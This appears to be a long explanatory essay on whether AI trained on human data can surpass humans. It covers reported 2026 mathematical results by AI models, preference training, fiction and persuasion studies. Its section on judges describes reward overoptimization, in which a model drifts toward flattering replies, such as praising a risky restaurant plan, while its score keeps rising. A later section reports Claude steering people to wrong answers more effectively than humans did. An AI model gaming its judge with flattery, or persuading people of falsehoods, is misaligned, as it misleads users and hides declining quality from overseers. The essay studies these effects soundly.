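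The two sides disagree about whether starting from human data has a lasting effect. In Go, researchers could compare a program that started from human games with one that started from nothing, and the human games gave no lasting advantage. Nobody has made the same comparison for language, because a model that starts from nothing gets no rewards. Sutton could answer that this is a reason to start with simpler experience, as a baby does, rather than text. But learning from experience in the world is slow. AlphaGo Zero could finish hundreds of thousands of games a day, whereas a health assistant might wait weeks to learn whether one piece of advice had lowered somebody's resting heart rate. A model trained on the medical literature can start with advice that is likely to work, so it needs far fewer trials.

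## Mathematical results that no human text contained

Silver and Sutton give new theorems as an example of what human data cannot contain, so mathematics is the hardest test of the claim that a language model can only say what a human would say. Language models passed this test several times in 2026 by producing results that no human text contained.

Claims that a result is new need checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) reports in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had only found answers already on the internet. The results below concern much more famous problems, so specialists would almost certainly have known of an earlier solution.

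A model could have reached a new mathematical result in several ways. It may have combined methods that people had published separately, or searched through more attempts than any person could make. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards may have taught it to reason in ways that imitation did not. It may also have produced an idea without any close precedent. More than one of these explanations may be true, and only the last would be hard to reconcile with the view that models just rearrange what people know. Whichever are true, a model's output need not be something a person would have written.

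### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of 1 gives about $2n$ pairs, since most points have four neighbours and each pair has two points. A spacing of one fifth gives about $6n$, because $5^2$ equals both $5^2+0^2$ and $3^2+4^2$, so a point far from the edge has twelve others at distance 1. Erdős pushed the count a little higher by using numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.

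In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. For some fixed $\varepsilon$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with more than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the proof came from a straightforward query to a chatbot and would probably have reached the top mathematics journal if people had found it without AI. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician who saw it early, calling it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

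The proof applies algebraic number theory to elementary geometry. AI in 15 (2026), a news podcast, reports that this surprised reviewers, and that sceptics pointed to how much the model relied on earlier literature. The proof is well described as a recombination of existing ideas. Erdős's own grids already depended on sums of squares, so the problem was linked to number theory from the start. But in 80 years, neither number theorists nor geometers had found the stronger connection that the proof uses.

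### A map that is invertible only up close

The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, no two points that are close together can land in the same place. The conjecture was that in that case no two points anywhere can land in the same place, and another polynomial map undoes the first. The one-dimensional case is easy, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

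On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. The announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The three coordinates of the map $F(x,y,z)$ are

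$$(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$
$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$
$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Anyone who can do fractions can check in a few minutes that the three points go to the same place. Ramos and colleagues confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle.

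The mathematician Terence Tao explained the example a day later on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Finding it by brute force looks highly unlikely, because the determinant of a map of this degree could contain about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel, and each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

The geometric explanation that Tao sets out starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The cubic $t^3-t$ is the product of $t$ and $t^2-1$, but also of $t-1$ and $t^2+t$, and of $t+1$ and $t^2-t$, so the product alone does not determine which of the three roots belonged to the linear factor. But a small change to the factors moves their roots only slightly. Anyone who knows roughly where the linear factor's root was can still identify it, provided that it never coincides with a root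 of the quadratic. Once a rule fixes the scale of the two factors and keeps their roots apart, multiplication is therefore invertible locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

The pairs still form a curved four-dimensional space, whereas the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Tao takes a three-dimensional slice and shows, by calculating in coordinates, that a polynomial change of variables completely flattens one kind of slice. Tao calls this a miracle and has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

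Every ingredient of this explanation is old, but mathematicians worked it out after they had the map, so it does not show how the model found it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation. Their own attempt explains which powers of the variables appear in the map, but not the coefficients. Since a candidate map is quick to check, a model could have tried and discarded many, but it would have needed some idea of where to look. Of the four results, this one has the best claim to contain a new idea, but its finished answer also reveals the least about how it was found. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

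### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds growing to infinity in a finite time. Both outcomes occur in a much simpler equation, in which a quantity $y$ grows at the rate $y^2 - y$. The $y^2$ term represents the way motion amplifies itself, and $-y$ represents friction. If $y$ starts at one half, it shrinks toward zero, but if it starts at 2, it becomes infinite at time 0.69. In a real fluid, the friction comes from viscosity, and nobody knew whether viscosity always prevents blow-up.

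The prize problem allows a smooth outside force to push on the fluid, and OpenAI's agents found a blow-up with such a force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, using a model the company had not released. OpenAI says the agents reached the solution on September 5, about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step.

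The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. A typist working full time at 40 words a minute would need about 20,000 years to write that much, roughly 100 billion words. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. No mathematician has ever been able to explore a problem on this scale, so search must be a large part of the explanation.

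However, two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the method that the agents used, which mathematicians call forcing. OpenAI also says that it steered some groups of agents, including the successful one, with follow-up prompts based on their intermediate results.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, disputes the credit. He and Alpöge had found a blow-up, again with an outside force, in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. According to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, vague rumours about this work prompted OpenAI to start. Buckmaster accuses the company of adopting their approach, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that he also raised the concern that private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may have played a role.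 OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work and says that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model. The title of Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* quotes a warning that Buckmaster says he received when he met OpenAI employees.

If the model learned from Buckmaster's notes, part of the solution already existed in human writing, though not in public. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did without OpenAI's training data and logs. But even on Buckmaster's account, as Scientific American relays it, OpenAI's model extended the result from the Euler equations to the full Navier–Stokes equations. In November, Tao reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge had produced a heavily AI-assisted proof of a blow-up with no outside force.

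### A shortcut that most experts thought impossible

A 3-SAT problem consists of $n$ switches and a list of conditions, each naming three switches and requiring at least one of them to be in a stated position. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying all settings takes $2^n$ steps, and the best algorithms before 2026 reduced this to about $2^{0.4n}$. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$ no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps, so such improvements have a limit.

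On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it. Both take time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

so the exponent, as a fraction of $n$, shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. It shrinks extremely slowly. Leaving out the constant hidden in the $O$, the fraction is 0.66 for $2^{100}$ switches and still 0.13 for $2^{10{,}000}$.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's version works. The algorithm converts the problem into a sum over a network of $K$ nodes, where a string of bits connects every two nodes and each node has a table indexed by its strings. It rewrites the network as a combination of simpler ones, some added and some subtracted, each quick to evaluate in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the merged network. Each level of this recursion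 relates a network to one with the square root as many nodes, and improves the exponent by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Squaring $K$ doubles its logarithm, so after $j$ levels $\log K$ is $2^j$ times as large and the exponent is smaller by the square root of that, $2^{j/2}$, which is the source of the $\sqrt{\log n}$ in the running time.

The algorithm is useless in practice. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's proof guarantees an advantage over the best earlier methods only above about $2^{2{,}200{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ switches, and lowered this threshold to $2^{8{,}600{,}000{,}000}$. Both numbers far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about $2^{266}$.

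OpenAI's model found its proof on October 16 and the company checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The checked version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but still refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Human researchers then spent ten days making the proof readable. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, also has a Lean proof, and the company says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input on the same day as OpenAI's model. Impagliazzo called the coincidence a complete shock, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The two algorithms are constructed differently, so one is unlikely to be a copy of the other. If the models did reach the result independently within a day, both had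 probably become able to exploit methods already in the literature, which is a better explanation than luck.

The Anthropic algorithm combines methods from distant fields. It uses networks of the kind physicists use to describe quantum systems, a 2001 technique for thinning out long lists of conditions, and properties of vertex algebras, which come from quantum field theory. A person would need to know all these subjects to see that they fit together, and few people had a reason to try. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis, although Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it for years. A model that continued human text in the most likely way would also have assumed the hypothesis, and most experts would have voted that it was true.

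Lance Fortnow wrote about the announcement two days later in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026), and other human researchers soon built on the result. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990 survives the refutation and can replace the refuted one in many proofs that a problem is hard, with only a tiny loss in the exponent. Strassle (2026) extended the speed-up from 3-SAT to every problem whose solutions are quick to check, in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*.

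In a paper that Majdoddin cites, OpenAI proved in October that multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes only about $n^{2.25}$ operations. In November, as Andreas Maier reported, it proved that no method can beat this exponent. The same month, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude's help. The formal version is about 17 million lines long, according to Life.ru's *Нейросеть Claude заявила о решении математической задачи 47-летней давности*.

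### What outsiders cannot see

A finished proof gives little evidence about how its author found it, and the companies have published only part of the other evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten proofs together with a document in which a model reconstructed how it had reached them. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not published the prompts or the reasoning the document drew on, and had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The number of failures matters for judging search, because ten solutions out of twelve attempts would suggest a method that works, while ten out of 10,000 would suggest that the model got lucky on a few. The reviewers of OpenAI's 3-SAT proof asked for all the raw data, and the company agreed to publish it.

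Anthropic described its process more fully for a smaller result in August, a new lower bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found the bound, using 31 million tokens in all. Anthropic says the decisive step built on important earlier work. The result clearly involved both search and recombination, and it cost thousands of times less than the Navier–Stokes result.

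In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a theorem about quantum games and left a stronger version open. OpenAI's model has since proved the stronger version. A month before that, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem without much progress. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the new proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped but overcomes the limitations of that paper's strategy.

The hardest question to settle is whether training on checkable rewards was responsible for these results. Mathematics provides many such rewards, and the experiments on smaller models suggest that training on them helps a model combine known skills. But the newer models probably also had more pretraining, more computing power and better software for coordinating agents. To separate these causes, a company would have to give the same problems to the same base model without reinforcement learning and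 let it use the same number of tokens. Nobody has published that comparison for any of these results.

The line between recombination and a new idea is also hard to draw. If a person had noticed that vertex algebras could speed up 3-SAT, mathematicians would have called it a brilliant idea. The evidence suggests that models can combine ideas from fields that people rarely connect, in most cases with a great deal of search. Byrnes put the ceiling for imitators at existing human knowledge, and these results are above it in the sense that nobody knew them. They are consistent with a weaker limit, that a model has to start from methods people have written down, but human mathematicians also start from those methods.

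### The Fields medallists' objection

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harms mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. AFP's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?* quotes their warning of a "destructive effect".

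Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy for advancing mathematical understanding, because a person could hardly solve one without understanding something new, which they could then explain. Impagliazzo says in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that people who solve a problem also share their thought process, which is often more valuable than the solution. He would have preferred a human to refute his hypothesis. If a model gives only the solution, the problem still counts as solved, but mathematicians learn less.

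The medallists themselves grant that models solve problems people could not, so this objection does not revive the claim that models can only say what a human would say. But a model that is superhuman at finding proofs may not be superhuman at making them intelligible, and no program can compute a reward for intelligibility. Explanations have arrived quickly so far, within a day for the Jacobian map, but human mathematicians led that work, with help from AI. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations, and Majdoddin's analysis of the 3-SAT algorithm relied on Claude models for much of the proving and writing. Impagliazzo expects AI to take over most of the solving and, "until next year, when AI progresses further", to leave verifying and explaining to people.

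### How far mathematics resembles Go

Whether a proof is valid, like who wins a game of Go, does not depend on what people think. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however strange the steps look. A reader who knew that most experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis might have marked a refutation as a mistake, just as commentators did with AlphaGo's move 37, but Lean checks only the steps. Human judgment is needed only to confirm that the statement in the file is the question mathematicians were asking. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic distinguishes this task from Lean's check in its notes on Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Mathematicians have also come to rely on Lean. According to a September post on Computational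 Complexity (2026), Buckmaster held back a result because it had not yet passed Lean.

Both fields also have rules that a program can be given at the start, and everything worth finding follows from those rules. A model can therefore discover a theorem without experiments, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about what models can do in medicine or history, where a new conclusion usually requires new observations.

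Mathematics is harder than Go to learn by self-play because it has no opponent. Every game of Go has a winner, but ten thousand attempts at an open problem may all fail, and the failures do not show whether the problem is slightly too hard, hopelessly hard or based on a false conjecture. A program can invent its own theorems to prove, but nearly all of them will be worthless, such as "8633 = 89 × 97". Mathematicians spend much of their effort choosing which questions are worth answering, a task Go players do not face. The companies have mostly taken their questions from human lists.

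Mathematics also has no equivalent of perfect play. No formula can use the length of a statement to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. With such a formula, a program could determine whether any statement has a proof by trying every possible proof up to the limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all statements. There will always be provable statements whose proofs are too long for people to find, and others whose proofs are too long for any given machine. The room for improvement beyond human mathematicians is therefore unlimited, unlike in Go, where perfect play is the limit. But no rating measures how much of that improvement a model has achieved. Even if a proof checker approved all 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, it could not identify the ones most worth reading.

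## What better than human means for prose and advice

People judge the quality of stories, essays and much everyday advice. No program can establish whether a short story is good, whereas a proof checker can verify a proof that every mathematician dislikes. If imitating people leads to a ceiling at human level anywhere, it should do so in prose and advice.

Whether imitating human text has a natural ceiling depends on what the text is for. If the aim is to pass as human, a perfect imitation is the best possible result. If the aim is to write text that readers prefer to human text, matching humans is not the limit, since readers could in principle choose the model's story every time. If the aim is an effect, such as raising money or giving advice that proves right, evaluators can measure the money raised or check the outcome without relying on readers' opinions of the prose.

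### Training on human preferences

Developers use a form of reinforcement learning, in which the score comes from human choices, to teach models to write what people like. This process usually has four steps.

1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score $r$ that predicts such choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer reply $i$ to reply $j$ with probability

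$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means noisier choices. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with replies in place of players.

3. An algorithm adjusts the language model towards replies with high scores. The reward model does the scoring because no person could read so many replies.
4. A limit on the divergence from the starting model stops the training from going too far.

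The judge can also be another language model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes the instructions for one judge, Claude Opus 4.1, which had to write a critique of each short story and then score it from 0 to 100. The instructions describe a judge who generally dislikes clichés and explicit philosophical musings, so training on those scores pushes a model towards that taste.

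### Where the judge's limit lies

Many people who could not write a good eulogy can tell which of two is better. Preference training uses this ability repeatedly. It makes the model's better replies more common, so the next comparisons are between better replies, and the model can end up writing better than any of its judges. This stops working when the judges can no longer tell better from worse, and their biases start to dominate before that. If judges add one point for flattery, a flattering reply still loses when it is five points worse than the other reply, but it wins when it is only half a point worse.

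Suppose a user asks a model whether to put their savings into a restaurant. Of its possible replies, 90 per cent are sound but dull and deserve 5 out of 10, 9 per cent are excellent and deserve 7, and 1 per cent just praise the plan and deserve 2. The judge scores the dull and excellent replies correctly but is biased toward praise and gives it 9. A program generates several replies and sends the user the one the judge scores highest.

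| Replies to choose from | Average score from the judge | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.22 | 5.15 |
| 4 | 5.77 | 5.49 |
| 15 | 6.87 | 5.89 |
| 50 | 7.78 | 5.01 |
| 500 | 8.99 | 2.03 |

Choosing from more replies, up to 15, mainly replaces dull advice with excellent advice, but choosing from many more mainly selects flattery. The judge's score rises throughout, so a developer who saw only that score would think the advice was still improving.

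*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this effect with one reward model standing in for the truth, because measuring it with people would have taken too many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same type of curve also fits methods that skip the separate reward model:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

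Here $R$ is the gain in true quality, $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance.

More human judgements push the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the qualities of possible replies as independent draws from a bell curve. They prove that $M$ comparisons can raise the average quality by at most

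$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the replies' quality and $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and a hundred times as many allow 4.7. In their experiments, reward models learned from up to 300,000 choices by a much larger one, and the predicted square root of a logarithm fitted the results closely.

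A reply 3.6 standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 6,000 attempts. On this account, the ceiling is roughly the best reply the starting model would write by luck, which has no fixed relation to the level of a human writer. The formula doesn't cover cases where developers collect fresh comparisons of the improved model's replies. It also treats the larger reward model's scores as correct, which is in doubt when the subject is literature.

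### Blind comparisons of fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, for $75 each. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, including 20 sample passages from each author. For 30 living authors, the researchers also finetuned a copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The odds ratios in the study correspond to these shares:

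| Readers and AI version | Chose AI for quality | Chose AI for style |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, prompted AI | 27% | 29% |
| General readers, prompted AI | 57% | 51% |
| Trained writers, finetuned AI | 58% | 74% |
| General readers, finetuned AI | 70% | 80% |

The trained writers clearly disliked the prompted models' prose, while the general readers slightly preferred it. Both groups preferred the finetuned versions, which cost a median of $81 per author to train and run.

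This finetuning used only imitation. The model learned to reproduce an author's passages from descriptions of their content, with no score for quality. So a model that imitated one excellent author more closely beat skilled writers who were attempting the same thing. Readers saw the author's original passage only as a reference for style, so the model's prose didn't have to compete with it. The result puts the model above promising professionals writing a page or two in another author's style, but doesn't show whether it could beat the author it copied.

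The general readers also disagreed a great deal with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about quality was 0.08 for the prompted passages and 0.12 for the finetuned ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among the trained writers. The general readers preferred AI on average, but that average preference hardly predicts what any one reader will choose.

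Larger tests with weaker controls point the same way. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages to the human ones. In 2025 the fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by established authors. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the 964 voters preferred the AI stories. But *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude had chosen the human passages in the Times quiz, and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) adds that short extracts don't need sustained coherence, and that longer pieces will probably favour human writers for now.

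Readers also care who wrote a text. In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg gave 1,498 adults either a human-written or an AI-generated story, and told half of them that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had. Participants rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to any story they believed a person had written. The study used three stories from literary journals and three made with ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it*, so the result may partly depend on the particular stories. If readers value a text partly because a person meant what it says, better wording can't supply that part of its value.

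Poetry has a longer record of such successes, though people did much of the work. In 2021 a collection credited to "Liza Gennart" won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original book of Slovak poetry. According to *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2 on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited its poems. GPT-2 was a weak model even then, and the book shows how much a judge with taste can achieve by selecting from many poems. More recent results are mixed. The poet Katha Pollitt wrote in The Nation that ChatGPT's imitations resembled her poems about as much as a shop mannequin resembles a person. In March 2026 the essayist Gwern asked GPT-5.4 Pro to improve a human poem, and concluded in *Human Perception at a Red Light* that the rewrites were better but most of the gains were local.

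Winning a literary prize might seem a stricter test than an online poll, but it shows only that a text pleased a particular jury. The organisers of Japan's Hoshi award for 2026 counted 491 of 2,107 entries as partly AI-created, yet three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. One of them had apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* describes a disputed case, in which detection software classified the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 as AI-generated. The author's agency maintains that he wrote it himself, and the organisers are investigating. The essay calls the story bad and blames the judges.

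### Why critics find the prose predictable

Sun (2026), in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, summarises her Atlantic article *The Human Skill That Eludes AI*, which gives three reasons for the weakness of AI prose: good writing is hard to evaluate and therefore hard to train for; it is not a business priority, so other training goals interfere with it; and it requires experience of real life.

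Sun considers evaluation the easiest of these problems to overcome. One worker who graded writing for a data company told her that the job included counting exclamation marks to assess tone. Expert judges can do much better. In a 2023 study she describes, literary agents, professors and writing students drew up 14 criteria for short stories, such as whether a story's turns are both surprising and appropriate. Human experts who used the criteria largely agreed with one another and consistently scored the models' stories below those of human writers. Sun has since written instructions for Claude based on her own taste, and finds Claude as good an editor as many people she has worked with.

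Models may well have better taste than their prose suggests. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used 1,389 very short stories to compare models at successive stages of training. The later stages made the models' writing more predictable but hardly increased their preference for predictable writing when judging.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measured this predictability in 28 models. Each model read the beginnings of professionally written stories, some from The New Yorker, and wrote the next sentence of each. The author's real sentence was typically two to four times as surprising to the model as its own. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to their own text, but Sui found the same pattern with measures designed to correct for this. The gap was wider for stories from The New Yorker than for those from writing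 workshops. More surprising text also tended to get higher ratings for quality, up to a point.

This fits poorly with the idea that imitation holds AI prose back. For a perfect imitator, the author's sentences would be exactly as surprising, on average, as its own, so the gap measures a failure to imitate. Base models also show this gap, but Sui found that it grows with the later training that turns them into assistants. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, complains in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that this stage suppresses a writer's voice. He and his colleagues often prefer models that score lower on popular tests of chat preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues' finetuning probably worked so well because it returned the model to imitating one distinctive person.

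Preference training also reduces variety, because a model gets the highest average score by giving the top-scoring reply every time. If raters give a comparison of time to a river 7.1 points and a comparison to a glacier 7.0, the model scores best by always writing about the river. It will still sometimes write about the glacier only because training also limits how far it can diverge from the starting model.

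In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, and reported that most compared time to a river or a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, while answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy. Answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, and even pairs that expressed different ideas had a similarity above 0.8 in 20 to 32 per cent of cases. They also found many less common metaphors besides the river and the weaver, and could increase variety by changing the prompt. But 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers they collected from 15 newer models compared time to a river. Neither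 study included answers from people, who may also favour the river metaphor.

Comparing single pieces cannot detect how much a model repeats itself. Readers may prefer its river metaphor to any one human metaphor and still be bored when they meet it for the fortieth time. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety, cites evidence that each additional AI essay adds less novelty to a collection than an additional human essay does. A model could therefore write the better story in most blind pairs and still produce a worse collection of stories than human writers would.

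### Persuasion against paid experts

Persuasion is easier to score reliably, because researchers can measure what people believe or do before and after a conversation. In some earlier studies models were more persuasive than people, and in others they were less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the setting explained much of the variation between these studies.

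In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave the human persuaders a much better chance of winning. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

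| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two studies was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

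The AI's lead came from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Holding the AI to human length and speed cut its lead over the coached debaters to zero, so under those limits it was about as good as some of the best debaters in the world. Without them, it won by making around 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. That result is still superhuman by the measure that matters to a campaign, but it isn't evidence that a model has found arguments beyond human reach. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

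### Advice that feels right

Advice needs a different score from persuasion, because an adviser who persuades people of something false has done harm. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured both. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to two-option questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader tried to steer them towards one option. When the persuader's task was to promote the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6 per cent of the time with Claude and 85.1 per cent with a person. When the task was to promote the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7 per cent of the time with Claude and 35.4 per cent with a person. Claude outperformed people at both tasks, and by a larger margin at deception, although people's honest advice left less room for improvement.

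People who receive advice often cannot tell whether it is accurate. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Ratings given at the end of a conversation would therefore reward a stream of confident claims, true or not, much as the judge in the restaurant example rewards praise.

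Where advice has a measurable outcome, such as whether a restaurant survives, that outcome is a better score than how much the owner liked the advice. A model that learned from thousands of such outcomes could become better than any human adviser. Its limit would be what can be predicted from the available facts, rather than human opinion. But these outcomes are hard to learn from, because restaurants take years to fail, owners ignore advice, and good plans can fail through bad luck. Other advice, such as whether to forgive a brother, has no agreed outcome to score, and nobody can rerun a life to compare the choices.

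### Whether prose has headroom

The best human prose is very unlikely to be the best possible prose. Authors work with limited time and one person's knowledge, and editors find things to improve in nearly every manuscript. Even a great novel has room for improvement if expert readers would prefer it with a single paragraph changed. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 opinions on each pair of answers and found that people often disagreed about which was better, so tailoring a text to one reader's taste could also make it please that reader more than a masterpiece written for everybody. Nobody knows whether the room for improvement amounts to a few better paragraphs or to something like the gap between professional Go players and KataGo.

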